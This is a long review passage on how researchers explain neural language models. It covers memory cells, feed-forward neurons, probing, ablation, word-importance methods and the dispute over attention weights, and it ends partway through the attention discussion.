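# Explaining neural language models: from single neurons to concepts and written descriptions

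## What a language model computes and what there is to explain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers choose its architecture, a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic steps, but they do not write the rules it uses to make predictions. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model predicts a large body of text well. Anyone with access to the weights can record every intermediate number the model produces while it processes a sentence. It is much harder to work out what those numbers mean in human terms, and the research field called interpretability studies that problem.

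Since about 2015, researchers have proposed different units for explaining language models: a single hidden unit, a word in the input, a linguistic property such as tense, a concept named in advance by a person, a pattern learned by a second network, and most recently a passage of prose written by another language model. Understanding these proposals requires knowing the computation they are meant to explain.

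### From text to a probability

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The capital city of France is". Before a language model processes this fragment, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name such as "Dursley" may be three: "D", "urs" and "ley".

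The model replaces each token with its row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors. The model then multiplies the vector at the last position, here the one for "is", by another matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A well-trained model gives "Paris" the highest probability. To produce longer text, software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

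### Recurrent networks and their memory cells

Until 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which go through a text one position at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each position to the next. A popular variant, long short-term memory (LSTM), carries a second vector as well, and the entries of that second vector are memory cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the arithmetic. At every step the network computes four numbers for each cell from the new input and the previous hidden state: three gates i, f and o, which lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value g between −1 and 1. Then:

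new cell value = f × old cell value + i × g

visible output = o × tanh(new cell value)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A cell keeps its number unchanged while gate f is 1 and gate i is 0, and loses that number when f is 0.

The networks in that study were tiny by present standards, with at most 512 cells per layer, and they predicted single characters of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. Some cells had an f gate above 0.9 nearly all the time, so they held their values over long stretches. Such a cell is a good candidate for inspection because it is one number that persists through the text. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by a cell's value and looked for patterns, and in this way found cells that track quotation marks and line length. *LSTMVis* (2016), a tool for similar inspection, could also display hidden states, but its developers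 found the cell values easier to work with.

### The transformer

A recurrent network processes a text one position at a time, so it can't make full use of hardware built to do many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, but later language models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder. During training, each layer processes all positions of a text at the same time. Each layer has two parts.

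The first part, attention, moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. For the current position and each earlier one, it multiplies the current query by that position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the rescaled sums into weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A head that put most of its weight at "is" on "France" would bring information about France to the position where the model makes its prediction.

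The second part is the feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It processes each position separately, and it contains the neurons.

Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds remains until another layer cancels it. Its axes are also arbitrary. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect the seventeenth number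 in the stream to mean anything by itself. Neurons are different because a non-linear function acts on each of them individually, so a rotation would change the result.

The stream is also narrow, typically with only a quarter as many dimensions as one feed-forward layer has neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. This crowding is the background to the hypothesis, called superposition, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

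### The two sides of a neuron

In a transformer the word "neuron" has a precise meaning. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the feed-forward layer as

h = act(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the incoming vector for one token, with d entries. The matrix W₁ expands it to a longer list, usually of 4d numbers; the function act changes each of these separately; and W₂ brings the list back to length d. (The formula leaves out small constant terms.) In the original transformer d was 512, the longer list had 2,048 entries, and act was the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A neuron is one entry of that longer list. Written out for neuron number j, the formula falls into two steps:

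activation of neuron j: aⱼ = act(x · kⱼ), where kⱼ is column j of W₁

output of the layer: h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where vⱼ is row j of W₂

A neuron has an input vector, kⱼ, which determines what makes it fire, and an output vector, vⱼ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. After training, both vectors are fixed, and only the activation varies from text to text.

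Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the input and output sides of neurons in a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons. They searched the training text for the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. They then multiplied its output vector vⱼ by the matrix that normally produces the final scores and found the highest-scoring token. One neuron in layer 15 activates on passages such as "owing in large", and its output vector gives the highest score to "part". The next word was "part" in 92% of the 50 passages that activated this neuron most strongly. The corresponding figure was 4% for a neuron in layer 12 whose highest-scoring token is "jail".

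The second case is more typical. In the lower ten layers, the token that a neuron's vector favoured almost never matched the token that came after the passage activating the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only about 3.5%, which is still thousands of times the chance rate. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Even so, an accurate description of what makes a neuron fire can reveal little about how it affects the model's output.

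Many current models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the two results to get its activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this type. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) therefore counts the two signs as separate "poles" of a neuron. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model by 2026 standards, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all.

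### What a unit correlates with and what the model uses

An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a model computes internally while processing a text, such as the value 0.2 for one neuron at one token or the whole residual-stream vector at that token. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in such a vector, treated as one unit, such as 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A concept is a pattern or property that a person can name and that a model may represent. Feldhus and Kopf's examples range from words that start with "anti-" to the names of capital cities.

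Suppose a neuron fires on every passage about France and on no others. The neuron correlates perfectly with the concept, but the model's answer "Paris" may not depend on it. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations, have the same limitation. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) observe in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a probe is trained independently of the model, so it may pick up information that the model never uses.

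To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it. In an ablation, they switch off part of the model and look for a change in the output. If the probability of "Paris" drops sharply without our France neuron, the model was relying on that neuron. The crude version sets the activation to zero. Rai and colleagues warn that the activation may never have been zero in training, so the output could change because later layers receive unfamiliar input. Replacing the activation with its average is safer but can fail in the same way. If a component's usual activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no real activation falls.

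A more careful procedure is to replace a component's activation with one from a second text. The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and on "The capital city of Italy is", then repeats the France run with one component's activation taken from the Italy run. If "Paris" becomes less likely relative to "Rome", the component mattered. Inserting the France activation into the Italy run instead tests whether that component is enough to make the model predict "Paris". The two experiments can disagree because a component can be necessary without being sufficient.

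Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, added and then subtracted the output vector of each neuron in Qwen3-8B and recorded the model's reply to "Who are you?" each time. When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." About 4% of the 884,736 replies named someone or something other than an AI. However, the changes to the activations were large. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector and were reduced only when the reply was incoherent. Such a result is good evidence that a direction can alter behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what the neuron does at its ordinary strength.

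### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for judging an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. If a model answers "Paris" only because that word often follows "capital", then the explanation "it recalled a fact about France" is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which may be worse for the judge than no explanation.

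Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. They argue that testing whether people work better with the explanations doesn't show this either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, even though the highlights had no connection with the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since each one simplifies, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

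### Where the approaches differ

Much of the disagreement since 2015 is about the choice of unit. Neurons are already there in the model. A direction can combine many neurons, but there are infinitely many directions, so some procedure has to select the ones worth naming. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who favour neurons, write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that by late 2026 most tools relied on learned features, on directions in the residual stream or on separate models that describe activations in words.

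A probe's vocabulary is limited to properties for which someone has prepared labelled examples, so it misses anything else the model represents. Free-form descriptions written by a language model avoid this limit, but, as Feldhus and Kopf note, they change with the prompt and with the model that writes them, which is itself opaque.

A researcher can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts when a unit fires, whether it predicts the effect of ablating the unit or changing its activation, or whether people find it convincing. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, and approaches that look successful have often been judged by different tests.

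### Timeline

- **June 2015:** inspection of single LSTM cells, by Karpathy and colleagues
- **2016:** word-importance scores, by Ribeiro and colleagues
- **June 2017:** the transformer, by Vaswani and colleagues
- **2018:** probing classifiers, by Conneau and colleagues; concept activation vectors, by Kim and colleagues
- **2019:** the dispute over attention weights, between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter
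- **December 2020:** feed-forward layers as key-value memories, by Geva and colleagues
- **2022:** the superposition hypothesis, by Elhage and colleagues
- **2023:** automated descriptions of neurons, by Bills and colleagues; sparse autoencoders, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues
- **October 2025:** feed-forward neurons set against sparse autoencoders, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)
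- **January 2026:** circuits made of neurons, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*
- **2026:** natural language autoencoders, a new item in the online feature library that hosts Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page
- **October 2026:** the call for a return to neurons, by Cammarata
- **November 2026:** neuron studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap; a dissent by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*

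## Single neurons as the unit of explanation

The neuron is the simplest unit of explanation because it is already part of the network. A researcher can read a neuron's activation without training a second model, which might introduce patterns of its own, and can switch neurons off one at a time. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, add that when a concept lines up with a single neuron, this is evidence that the network has separated that concept from others. They also identify the main limitation, which is that explanations of single neurons cannot detect a concept spread over many neurons.

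In 2015, when the evidence consisted of a few striking memory cells, nobody knew how much of a language model was spread out in this way.

### Cells for quotation marks and line length

A programmer could easily set weights by hand that make an LSTM cell remember whether the text is inside a quotation, but it was less clear that training would find such weights. Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks by tracing each error back through only 100 characters, so training could not directly link a prediction to a quotation mark 200 characters earlier.

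Even so, one cell switched on inside quotations and stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect it first learned from short quotations and then generalised to long ones. Another cell started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line break, so it tracked line length. In the network trained on Linux source code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition after an "if", and one grew stronger with deeper indentation.

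Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of memory helps. The best recurrent network predicted *War and Peace* better than a statistical model that looked at the previous 20 characters, and an LSTM's advantage over that model showed up on special characters that depend on distant context. But these results are about whole networks. Coloured text doesn't show that any particular cell contributes to the better predictions, and someone who scrolls through hundreds of cells will naturally notice the ones with clear patterns.

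*LSTMVis* reported that such inspection had turned up interpretable patterns "but also significant noise", and introduced a tool to make it more disciplined. The user marks a stretch of text, such as a noun phrase, and sets a threshold. The tool picks out the cells whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the stretch, then searches a large body of text for other passages where the same cells are on together and displays them beside annotations such as parts of speech. If the matches are not noun phrases, the user has to revise or drop the hypothesis that these cells track noun phrases. The user is already studying a group of cells here rather than a single one.

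### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. Training on over 82 million reviews took about a month. The network received no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

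Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a logistic regression classifier on the final values of all the units. They used an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. One unit stood out among those that contributed most. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of its values had two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

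Radford and colleagues took the small gap to mean that one number held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, that one number is enough, because other units could hold copies of the same information without changing the comparison.

They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained cheerful sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

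Radford and colleagues called it an open question why sentiment ended up in a single unit, but they pointed out that an LSTM's gates multiply vectors entry by entry, which may lead the network to align concepts with individual units. The training data also affected what the network represented. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier using all the units improved by little more than one percentage point when the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Hospitality and location rarely come up in product reviews, so training on those reviews did little to make the network represent them.

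### Ranking neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned this kind of discovery into a general procedure. They recorded the activations of LSTM translation and language models for each word of about 20,000 sentences, and trained a classifier to predict a label such as the word's part of speech. The classifier minimised

−Σ log P(correct label | activations) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

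where θ stands for its weights. The λ₁ term favours a few sharply focused neurons, and the λ₂ term keeps groups of correlated neurons together. The absolute size of a neuron's weight for a label then gives its rank.

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set all but a tenth of the activations to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy again. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% when they kept the top tenth of neurons and to 15.8% when they kept the bottom tenth, so the ranking identified the neurons the classifier relied on. But a new classifier trained on the bottom tenth alone reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for the top tenth, which shows that neurons the first classifier barely used still contained much of the information.

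These figures look less impressive beside a baseline from the same experiment, which gave every word its most frequent tag without using any activations and was right 91.6% of the time. A neuron that helps to predict "noun" may therefore respond to certain common words rather than to nouns in general. The individual examples are more persuasive. Of the ten words that most strongly activated neuron 1925 of an English–French model, nine were names of months and the other was "presidential". Only a couple of neurons were associated with months, compared with several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

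This method can only find properties that somebody has labelled. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) avoided labels by comparing networks. They reasoned that a property important to the task should emerge in more than one network. For each of six tasks (translating into five languages and copying English), they trained three models on different data, 18 in all. One of their scores for a neuron was the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between its activations and those of any neuron in any other model.

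Erasing the 50 highest-ranked of 500 neurons in an English–Spanish translation model lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, on a 100-point scale of how closely a translation matches a human one. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons tracked the position of a word in the sentence, and position accounted for 92% of the variation in one of them. Another neuron responded to numbers at the beginning of a sentence but not elsewhere, apparently detecting items in a list. Researchers would be unlikely to prepare a labelled dataset to look for this pattern.

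The same experiments contain evidence against using single neurons as the unit of explanation. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions, chosen so that they matched across models. Erasing just five of these lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, nearly as much as erasing 50 neurons, so directions were the more compact unit for this purpose.

Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translations. For each grammatical property, they found the neurons that best predicted it in the translated word and set them to a value calculated from their average activations with and without the property. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases, while lowering the BLEU score by about 2 points, and turned present into past in 49%. The best success rates were 37% for singular and plural and 21% for grammatical gender, both with five neurons. Changing more neurons did not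 help. Tense seems to have been more concentrated in individual neurons than gender was.

Dalvi and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking by erasing neurons in the order each gave. Erasing them in the part-of-speech classifier's order damaged translation less than erasing them in the order given by the comparison across networks. So the neurons most useful for predicting a word's part of speech were not the ones that affected translation most.

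### Switching off units one at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, started with a behavior, subject-verb number agreement, and searched for the units responsible. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys" even though "car" is closer. They counted a language model as correct when it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets".

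Their model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text, with no special training in agreement. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Zeroing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance for only two units, and only on the hard sentences, where the noun between the subject and verb differs in number from the subject. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

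| Subject and intervening noun | Intact model | Unit switched off | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural, then singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| singular, then plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |

Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the two units work. Between the subject and the verb, each cell's forget gate (f) stayed near 1 and its input gate (i) near 0, so the cell stored the subject's number and ignored the noun in between. To find what controlled the gates, the researchers trained a regression to predict how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word, and examined the units with large weights. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rose between the subject and the verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb intervened. The unit's connections to the forget gates of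 both number units were exceptionally positive, and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, so its activity kept the stored number in place until the verb arrived.

This is the strongest result of the period for single neurons, because it combines an ablation, a record of the units' behaviour and an analysis of the connections between them. The key findings also held in versions of the model trained from different random starting weights. However, the result covers only one grammatical construction. When the verb came right after the subject, removing either unit made no notable difference, since at least ten other units also carried number over short distances. These short-range units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units were nearly always right even when the model chose the wrong verb, and suspected that the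 short-range units were interfering.

The choice of test sentences also mattered. On sentences taken from real text, switching off unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Without the constructed sentences, the researchers could have missed unit 988.

### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

A label such as "plural" suits a neuron that does one thing. Mu and Andreas wanted descriptions for less tidy neurons, so they searched for combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. They scored a formula by its overlap with the neuron's activity:

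IoU = (inputs where the neuron fires and the formula is true) ÷ (inputs where at least one of these holds)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and a score of 1 would be a perfect match. The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the program uses a shortcut called beam search. It starts with single concepts, adds one more at a time, and keeps only the ten best candidates at each step.

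Mu and Andreas applied the method to an image classifier and to a model for natural language inference. The language model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The available concepts were the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech, and the degree of word overlap between the two sentences. The formulas exposed crude shortcuts. For example, unit 39 fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody", with a few exceptions, and its output weights pushed the model towards "contradiction". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly accepted "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the premise left it open, but the model answered "contradiction".

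The better a short formula fitted a neuron in this model, the less accurate the model was on inputs where that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the available concepts. Recognising a scene depends on the objects in it, whereas a rule about individual words is too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

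A high score doesn't guarantee a useful description. The formula for unit 473 was true, roughly, when the premise contained a noun and the hypothesis contained none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". It scored 0.586, higher than the formula for unit 39 (0.465), yet Mu and Andreas marked the unit "unclear". Nearly every premise contains a noun, so this formula is true of most inputs and will overlap with any neuron that fires often.

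The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas did not validate the approach. That seems a little harsh, since the altered sentences test whether the formulas predict the model's behaviour. But there are only a few of these sentences, all made by hand, and Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

Beam search might miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that is certain to find it under the usual restrictions, in about the time that beam search takes. Where concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas that beam search had found were not the best available. They tested only image networks, so the figure for language models is unknown. A better search also doesn't help with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated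 things. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of a sample of 128 image neurons to be polysemantic.

### Feed-forward neurons as memories

The language models described so far were recurrent networks. In an influential paper on transformers, Geva and colleagues interpreted each feed-forward neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's input weights are the key, and its output weights are the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches the text. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, so an understandable account of them would cover much of the model.

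To find out what the keys match, they sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of their 16-layer model. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the texts. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers, the texts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

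These results are weaker than they seem. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, but only one student examined each neuron, so nobody checked whether a second person would see the same patterns. Each neuron's 25 strongest examples may also differ from the texts on which it fires moderately.

The outputs fit less well with the idea of a memory with separate entries. Between 10 and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output gave its highest score to a token that was not the top-scoring token for any single neuron in the layer. Geva and colleagues concluded that a layer usually combines many memories to produce its output instead of looking up one.

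In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) claimed that particular neurons express particular facts. They studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, trained to fill in missing words. For a fact such as a country's capital, they gave BERT several differently worded sentences with the answer missing. They raised each feed-forward neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons that scored highly across the wordings the fact's "knowledge neurons", and usually found only a handful. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling them raised it by a similar amount.

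Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, disputed the interpretation. Using the same method, they found neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, and could edit the model's behaviour on those patterns too. Changing the neurons shifted probabilities, but often not enough to change the model's answer. They also tested a related editing method that rewrites feed-forward weights, and the new "facts" did not reliably carry over when they reversed the relation or used a synonym. A model that had learned a fact rather than a pattern of words should pass such tests. Niu and colleagues accept that feed-forward weights store complex patterns, but they deny that these amount to knowledge. The ablations of Dai and colleagues still show that the neurons affect particular answers,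 but not that the model stores the fact in them.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Many of these descriptions are based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that such texts can be badly misleading. They collected the strongest examples for the same BERT neuron from several bodies of text, including Wikipedia and novels. The examples from one source often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed from one source to the next.

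"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the misleading similarity among a neuron's strongest examples partly to the data. Any one body of text covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and these sentences form clusters in the space of BERT's activations. A neuron's strongest examples tend to come from whichever cluster lies furthest along its axis, so they look alike even if the neuron responds to something much more complicated. The same illusion appeared for combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not remove it.

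Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. This precaution does not solve the problem, and older descriptions remain in doubt unless someone repeats the work on other text. Geva and colleagues, for instance, took all their examples from Wikipedia. The number units of Lakretz and colleagues are less open to this doubt, because the evidence for them comes from ablation in sentences built for the purpose.

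### What a ranking measures

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two problems with neuron rankings. First, researchers usually judged a ranking by how well a classifier could predict the concept from the top neurons, but a good result may reflect a good classifier rather than a good ranking. Second, rankings identify neurons that contain information about a concept, which are not necessarily the neurons the model uses. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen a sign of this second problem in translation.

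Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured the first problem in BERT. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small sets of neurons. Accuracy was between 91 and 95% with 30 neurons chosen by one of four ranking methods, compared with 81% for 30 random neurons. With 100 random neurons it was 92%, so the classifier could learn the task almost regardless of which neurons it received. Training the underlying model also made only a small difference in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, where similar classifiers scored 0.827 on the feed-forward neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B and 0.798 on a transformer with random weights.

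Fan and colleagues instead compared six ways of ranking neurons, scoring each by how much its top neurons agreed with those of the others. The simplest method scored highest, at 0.532. It uses no classifier and subtracts a neuron's average activation on all other words from its average on words that belong to the concept. The method of Dalvi and colleagues scored 0.514, and a random choice scored 0.021. A classifier with only the λ₂ penalty, which had come first in the accuracy test, scored 0.362.

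This deals with part of the first complaint, since a method can no longer win just because it resembles the classifier used to evaluate it. But because the score measures agreement, a group of similar methods could outvote a better one, and a method that found neurons the others all missed would score badly, as Fan and colleagues concede. Their comparison doesn't address the second complaint, because votes among rankings cannot show whether BERT uses the neurons. Testing that requires an intervention on the model, like those of Bau and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues.

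The word "neuron" also has different meanings in this comparison. The 768 neurons per layer that Fan and colleagues studied are entries of the layer's output vector, not units inside its feed-forward part. These entries belong to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so poor results for them are only weak evidence against using feed-forward neurons, such as those Geva and colleagues studied, as units of explanation.

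## Word importance, attention weights and written reasons for a single prediction

Studies of neurons try to explain what the parts of a network do, but a person affected by one decision usually wants to know why the model gave that output for that text. Most explanation research in language processing in the late 2010s addressed this question. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* calls the answer a local explanation and gives accountability as perhaps the main reason for wanting one. If a model's mistake harms someone, its operator may have to explain that particular output, and the EU's data protection law already suggests a right to such an explanation.

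### Three ways to score a word

A classifier scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives 0.01 to a rambling review whose author wonders whether to leave the cinema or go to sleep, and then concludes "what a waste of time". How much did the word "waste" contribute to this score?

The simplest test is to delete the word and run the classifier again:

importance of a word = |output for the full review − output without that word|

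If deleting "waste" raised the output from 0.01 to 0.20, the word would score 0.19. But the review contains other complaints, so the output might stay near 0.01 even though "waste" had contributed to the prediction. Deleting words also produces sentences unlike those in the training data.

Gradient methods score words without deleting any of them. The network receives each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that 1 became slightly larger or smaller, and its absolute size is the word's score. One backward calculation through the network gives the scores for all the words, while deletion needs a separate run for each. However, the gradient measures the effect of only a tiny change, and a word in a real review is either present or absent. When a classifier is very confident, its output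 may hardly respond to small changes in any word.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a third method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The program makes many copies of the review with different words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

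Here z₁ is 1 if the first word is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing, and so on. The fit gives more influence to copies that resemble the original and gives nonzero weights to only a few words. A large negative weight for "waste" would mean that the word pushed the output towards "negative". LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

LIME can expose a classifier that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes one that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's explanations revealed that it depended on a quirk of the dataset, so it would fail on other writing about the two subjects. The explanations need checking too. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that fitting the simple formula introduces uncertainty. For instance, a new random set of copies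 can produce different weights.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to provide word importance scores without a separate explanation method. The classifiers in this debate were mostly LSTMs with one attention layer on top, not transformers. The LSTM processed the review in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. The attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words by these weights and presented the picture as an explanation.

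In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights lead to a different prediction. Both should be true if pictures of attention weights are faithful explanations.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On messages about hockey and baseball, attention's agreement with gradients was only about 0.1. Deletion and gradients generally agreed more with each other than either did with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.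 Their explanation is that an LSTM's hidden state at "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a weight at that position isn't a weight on that word alone.

The second test changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In the review that called the film a waste of time, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words give the diagnosis away and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

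Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions drawn from the altered weights. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace had removed that part and adjusted the weights separately for every review. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 179 weights combine into a single output number, and many combinations should be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

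"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first was to give every word equal weight. This barely affected accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. Another was to retrain the LSTM from different random starting points and measure how much attention varied. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those records less surprising.

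For the third test, they trained a new network to imitate the original's outputs while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. On IMDB, one such network matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

In the last test, a simple network received the attention weights and processed each word without its context. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

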